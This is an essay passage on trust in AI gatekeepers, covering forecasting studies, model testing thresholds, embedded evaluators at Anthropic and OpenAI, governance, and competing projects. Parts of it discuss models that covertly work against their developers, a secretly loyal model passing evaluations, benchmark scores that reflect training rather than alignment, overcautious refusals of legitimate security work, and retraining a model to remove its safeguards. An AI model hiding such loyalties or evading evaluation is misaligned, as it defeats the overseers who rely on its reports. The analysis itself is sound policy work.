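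A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question would bring two people's estimates together. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5 percent. Some answers would widen the gap. If, by 2030, fewer than three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would put the risk at about 32 percent, while the median skeptic would stay at 0.1 percent.

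The results also involved trust in a way the questions were not designed to study. For each group, the most informative question answerable by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, those people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group, they were alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is trust in someone's judgment, which differs from trust that a government or company will not abuse its power.

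None of the study's questions was about whether a gatekeeper would be honest. The closest were about policy, such as whether the American government would require tests before companies deploy AI, and the median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast after learning the answer. The study also defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that left the world with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count. The results therefore don't show how much trust matters to people who fear such a dictatorship.

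Nobody seems to have applied this method to trust in gatekeepers. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, locates disagreements in another way, by sorting arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. That could help to find the right questions, but trust might be hard to spot. The claim that officials would abuse a licensing power looks like a causal premise about politics, even if the speaker believes it only because he distrusts officials.

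A study of trust could start from a forecast about policy. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that restricted access will turn out better than wide access. She puts the chance that a public inquiry will catch her government using a restricted model against its opponents by 2030 at 20 percent. If it did, she would lower her 60 percent to 30. If it didn't, she would have to raise it to 67.5. On average, the answer would move her by 12 percentage points. She gives a breakthrough in alignment the same 20 percent chance, but it would raise her estimate only to 62 percent, and its absence would lower it to 59.5. The average movement is 0.8 points, so trust in the government is 15 times as important to her by this simple measure. (Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic one, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities.)

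Her answers alone would not explain why she disagrees with anyone. An opponent of restricted access might see the same inquiry as proof that he was right, while one of her allies might say the system had worked because the government's abuse had come to light. The scandal would then drive those two further apart. Researchers would have to ask both sides the same questions and calculate how much each answer contributed to the change in the gap between them.

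The researchers would also have to word the questions carefully. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a conditional forecast can mean either what would follow if one event changed and everything else stayed the same, or what a person would believe on learning that the event had happened. They think most of their participants answered the second way. Someone who learns that a government has abused a restricted model also learns that the model was powerful enough to be worth abusing, so she might become more afraid of terrorists getting such a model. To find out whether trust itself affects her fear, the researchers would have to tell her that the model's abilities are the same whether the government is honest or corrupt.

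## Arrangements meant to reduce the need for trust

People who trust different gatekeepers might still accept the same arrangement if less depended on the gatekeeper's character. Bank customers don't have to agree about a bank's directors when examiners inspect its books and an insurer guarantees their deposits, although they do have to trust the examiners and the insurer. Proposals for AI also move trust from one party to another, which can be an improvement if the new party has less to gain from abusing that trust or can do less damage.

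### Exempting models that run at home

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin proposed exempting models that run on consumer hardware and regulating only the largest. This arrangement would require little trust in whoever enforces the rules. Police enforcing a ban on small models would have to search people's laptops, whereas the largest models need data centers, which inspectors can find. A later government could repeal the exemption, but it could not delete the copies people already had. That would reassure people who fear the later government but alarm those who fear terrorists.

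People would still have to trust the public with whatever a home computer can run, and home computers will run better models every year. AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that continues, and the best home models are 18 months behind the frontier, they can handle tasks only about a fourteenth as long as frontier models can. But in another 18 months, home computers would be able to run the equivalent of today's frontier model. If that model is too dangerous to release now, the exemption just delays its release, which helps only if defenses improve in the meantime. Lawmakers could exclude small models with dangerous abilities from the exemption, but then someone would have to test small models too.

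The exemption also offers limited protection against concentrated power, because it would give Gladstein's dissident privacy but leave her government with far more AI than she has.

### Testing every model above a threshold

In July, Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Whether a model must be tested would then depend on what it can do instead of where it runs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure, provided that smaller developers are exempt. But its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) warns that a rich company can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team, and that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

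It is hard to find anyone who should set the threshold. A company would benefit from one just above its own model and just below its rival's. Officials could move the threshold to catch a company they dislike, and Judge Lin's ruling that the government unlawfully punished Anthropic makes this a realistic worry. Professional evaluators know the most about testing, but they get more work when more tests are required.

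Regulators can check how much computing power a developer used, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount, so a fixed limit would exempt increasingly capable models. A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely. However, nobody knows whether a model exceeds that threshold until it is tested, so even small developers might need to run a cheap screening test.

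A legislature could reduce the regulator's discretion by deciding in advance which results count as a failure, but this is easier for some dangers than for others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. A regulator would therefore need much more judgment to assess misalignment than to assess, say, how well a model finds software flaws.

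Tests just before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. According to Mishcon de Reya, OpenAI took around ten days to discover that its own models were responsible. To find such problems sooner, external evaluators would have to work inside the company.

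### Outside evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but that some of the evidence about its models is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can examine that evidence and publish their conclusions.

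In October, Anthropic began giving six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. Syzov (2026), a reporter for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

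In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the five arrangements. It draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which gives more of Apollo's terms.

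| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
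| Further limits on publication | None announced | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether they consider a redaction justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

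Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees can tell evaluators what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

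*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first big report on Anthropic under such terms, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the report, which sounds much broader than a few narrow categories. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they have to trust METR's account of what it shows.

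Even so, access showed outsiders a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the company's figures that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

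A harder problem is that the companies can end these arrangements. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Revoking access would at least be visible, and might embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement. That gives METR some power, though less if the public loses interest.

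Evaluators can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better and plans to propose, by December 15, how governments could support evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides which further requests for access to grant. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had also chosen the subjects it wanted outside evaluators to cover, and principles that include time to fix problems before publication.

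These evaluators mostly look for misaligned models and weak safeguards rather than abuse by the company's leaders. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive might pass, because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. People who fear concentrated power would want evaluators to check who can change a model's training, who can use the strongest models without safeguards, and what those people ask the models to do.

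### Limits on leaders

A company can also limit its own leaders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share, held by the seven founders through their own company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity but can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

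This structure would make it hard for investors to push for faster growth at the expense of safety. It is less clear whether it could restrain the founders. The public has to trust the trustees to notice problems and choose directors who will act, though most of what the trustees know probably comes from the people they oversee. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic's rules allow for amendments to it. If the trustees prove too weak, public shareholders cannot step in, because the founders can outvote them. Someone who fears concentrated power may see seven people with a permanent majority as more of a problem than a safeguard, even if they give away most of their money.

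Better information would make such a body stronger. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. The committee will learn things that the public does not, without relying on the company's managers. But neither a committee nor a trust can do much about a government order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off its best models in June.

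### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared that replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove a protection against coups. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders could restore some of that protection. A military model could refuse to arrest members of parliament or fire on a peaceful crowd, and could report the order to a court or a legislative committee. In principle, this is compatible with the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose, since the model would refuse only what the law forbids.

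Someone has to decide what the model counts as unlawful. If the developer decides, the Pentagon will again complain that a supplier has a veto over military operations. If the government decides, it can train the model to treat the president's lawyers as always right. A model might also face two people who both claim to have won an election, and a court could take weeks to decide which one commands the army. For doubtful orders, developers could train the model to wait until several officials from different institutions agree, although an army under attack could not always wait.

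This safeguard would work better against a sudden coup than against an elected government that removes its opponents' rights one law at a time, because each order might be lawful when the model receives it. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguard by retraining the model to obey, whether they are a terrorist with an open model or a general with a military one. Inspectors could detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights in use with that of the version that passed the tests, but then people would have to trust the inspectors and whoever gives them access.

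Someone who thinks alignment is hard may doubt that a model will refuse the right orders, and may not want to teach powerful AI to overrule its commanders at all.

### Several projects instead of one

Rivals can also limit a gatekeeper's power. In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Forethought considered whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. A single project would stop Western companies from racing one another, which might leave more time for safety, but it could also push China to race harder. A government could concentrate its security experts on one project, but foreign spies could concentrate on it too. The clearest disadvantage was that a single project would have no domestic rival to limit its power. Forethought tentatively opposed merging for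 this reason, while stressing how uncertain the question was.

With several projects, the public would rely less on any one developer's goodwill and more on competition. A company that learns its rival has built a secretly loyal model has a commercial as well as a moral reason to expose it. But rivals also share some interests, such as keeping rules weak, and competition may lead all of them to be less careful, leaving the public with several careless developers instead of one overbearing one.

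Publicly funded open research, such as Konwinski's research commons, could provide experts on frontier models who don't work for the companies that sell them. It would also help with evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need to be able to repeat one another's tests, which may require access to a model's weights. Researchers with strong models of their own could at least develop and compare methods in the open. They would have to trust their funders not to cut them off after an embarrassing result, so it would be safer to have several governments and foundations fund them than a single ministry. The public would have to trust the researchers not to publish a model or method that helps someone build a weapon.

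### Who checks the checkers

Each of these arrangements relies on someone who could also fail. METR checks Anthropic, and a government agency could check METR, but someone would have to check the agency. No arrangement would be safe if safety required a final inspector whom nobody needed to check.

The best reply is that no final inspector is needed if independent parties with opposed interests can check one another. A court can overrule a minister, voters can replace the government that appoints judges, and a newspaper can investigate all of them. They don't need to be especially honest, as long as they are unlikely to want to hide the same thing. Cotra would extend this to AI by having the evidence about risk published, so people would not have to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. But some of this evidence could help competitors or attackers, which was Anthropic's reason for inviting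 evaluators instead of publishing everything.

Having several evaluators protects against abuse much better when they are independent. If one evaluator has a 10 percent chance of missing or concealing an abuse, three independent evaluators have only a 0.1 percent chance of all doing so. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that something silences all three at once, such as a secrecy order or pressure from a shared funder, the chance of failure rises to about 5.1 percent. Adding a hundred more evaluators who could be silenced the same way would hardly reduce it. Adding one with a different funder, in a different country, might reduce it more.

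Spreading trust among more parties helps when only one needs to be honest, as in exposing an abuse, but does harm when one careless party is enough to cause a disaster. If five projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 41 percent. Someone who mainly fears abuse will therefore see five projects as five potential whistleblowers, while someone who mainly fears misuse will see five targets for theft. Both could accept many independent overseers for a few well-guarded models, though each overseer with deep access could also leak secrets.

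Vetoes can also block good releases. If three overseers can each veto a release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of vetoing a good one, about 27 percent of good releases will be blocked. Giving overseers the power to publish rather than block reduces this risk, but publication may not stop a leader who no longer cares about public opinion.

People who fear misuse also object that checks on gatekeepers do nothing about weights that are already public. Only better defenses and more care before the next release would help with this danger. Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that, in cybersecurity, defenders should assume attackers have the same tools they do and should build systems that stay secure anyway.

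People who fear concentrated power object that rules against misuse can serve other ends. Mishcon de Reya favors tiers of access with real accountability, because companies' models often refuse legitimate work by security professionals. Such tiers could help these professionals without opening the strongest models to everyone. But accountability requires records of who has access and what they do with it, and a government could use the same records to find its critics. Lawmakers could guard against this by requiring a judge's approval for every search, or by having the rules expire after a few years unless a new legislature renews them. An expiry date is more reliable than a promise to relax the rules later, since the rules lapse if nobody acts, but it fails if the government has by then become strong enough to be sure of renewal.
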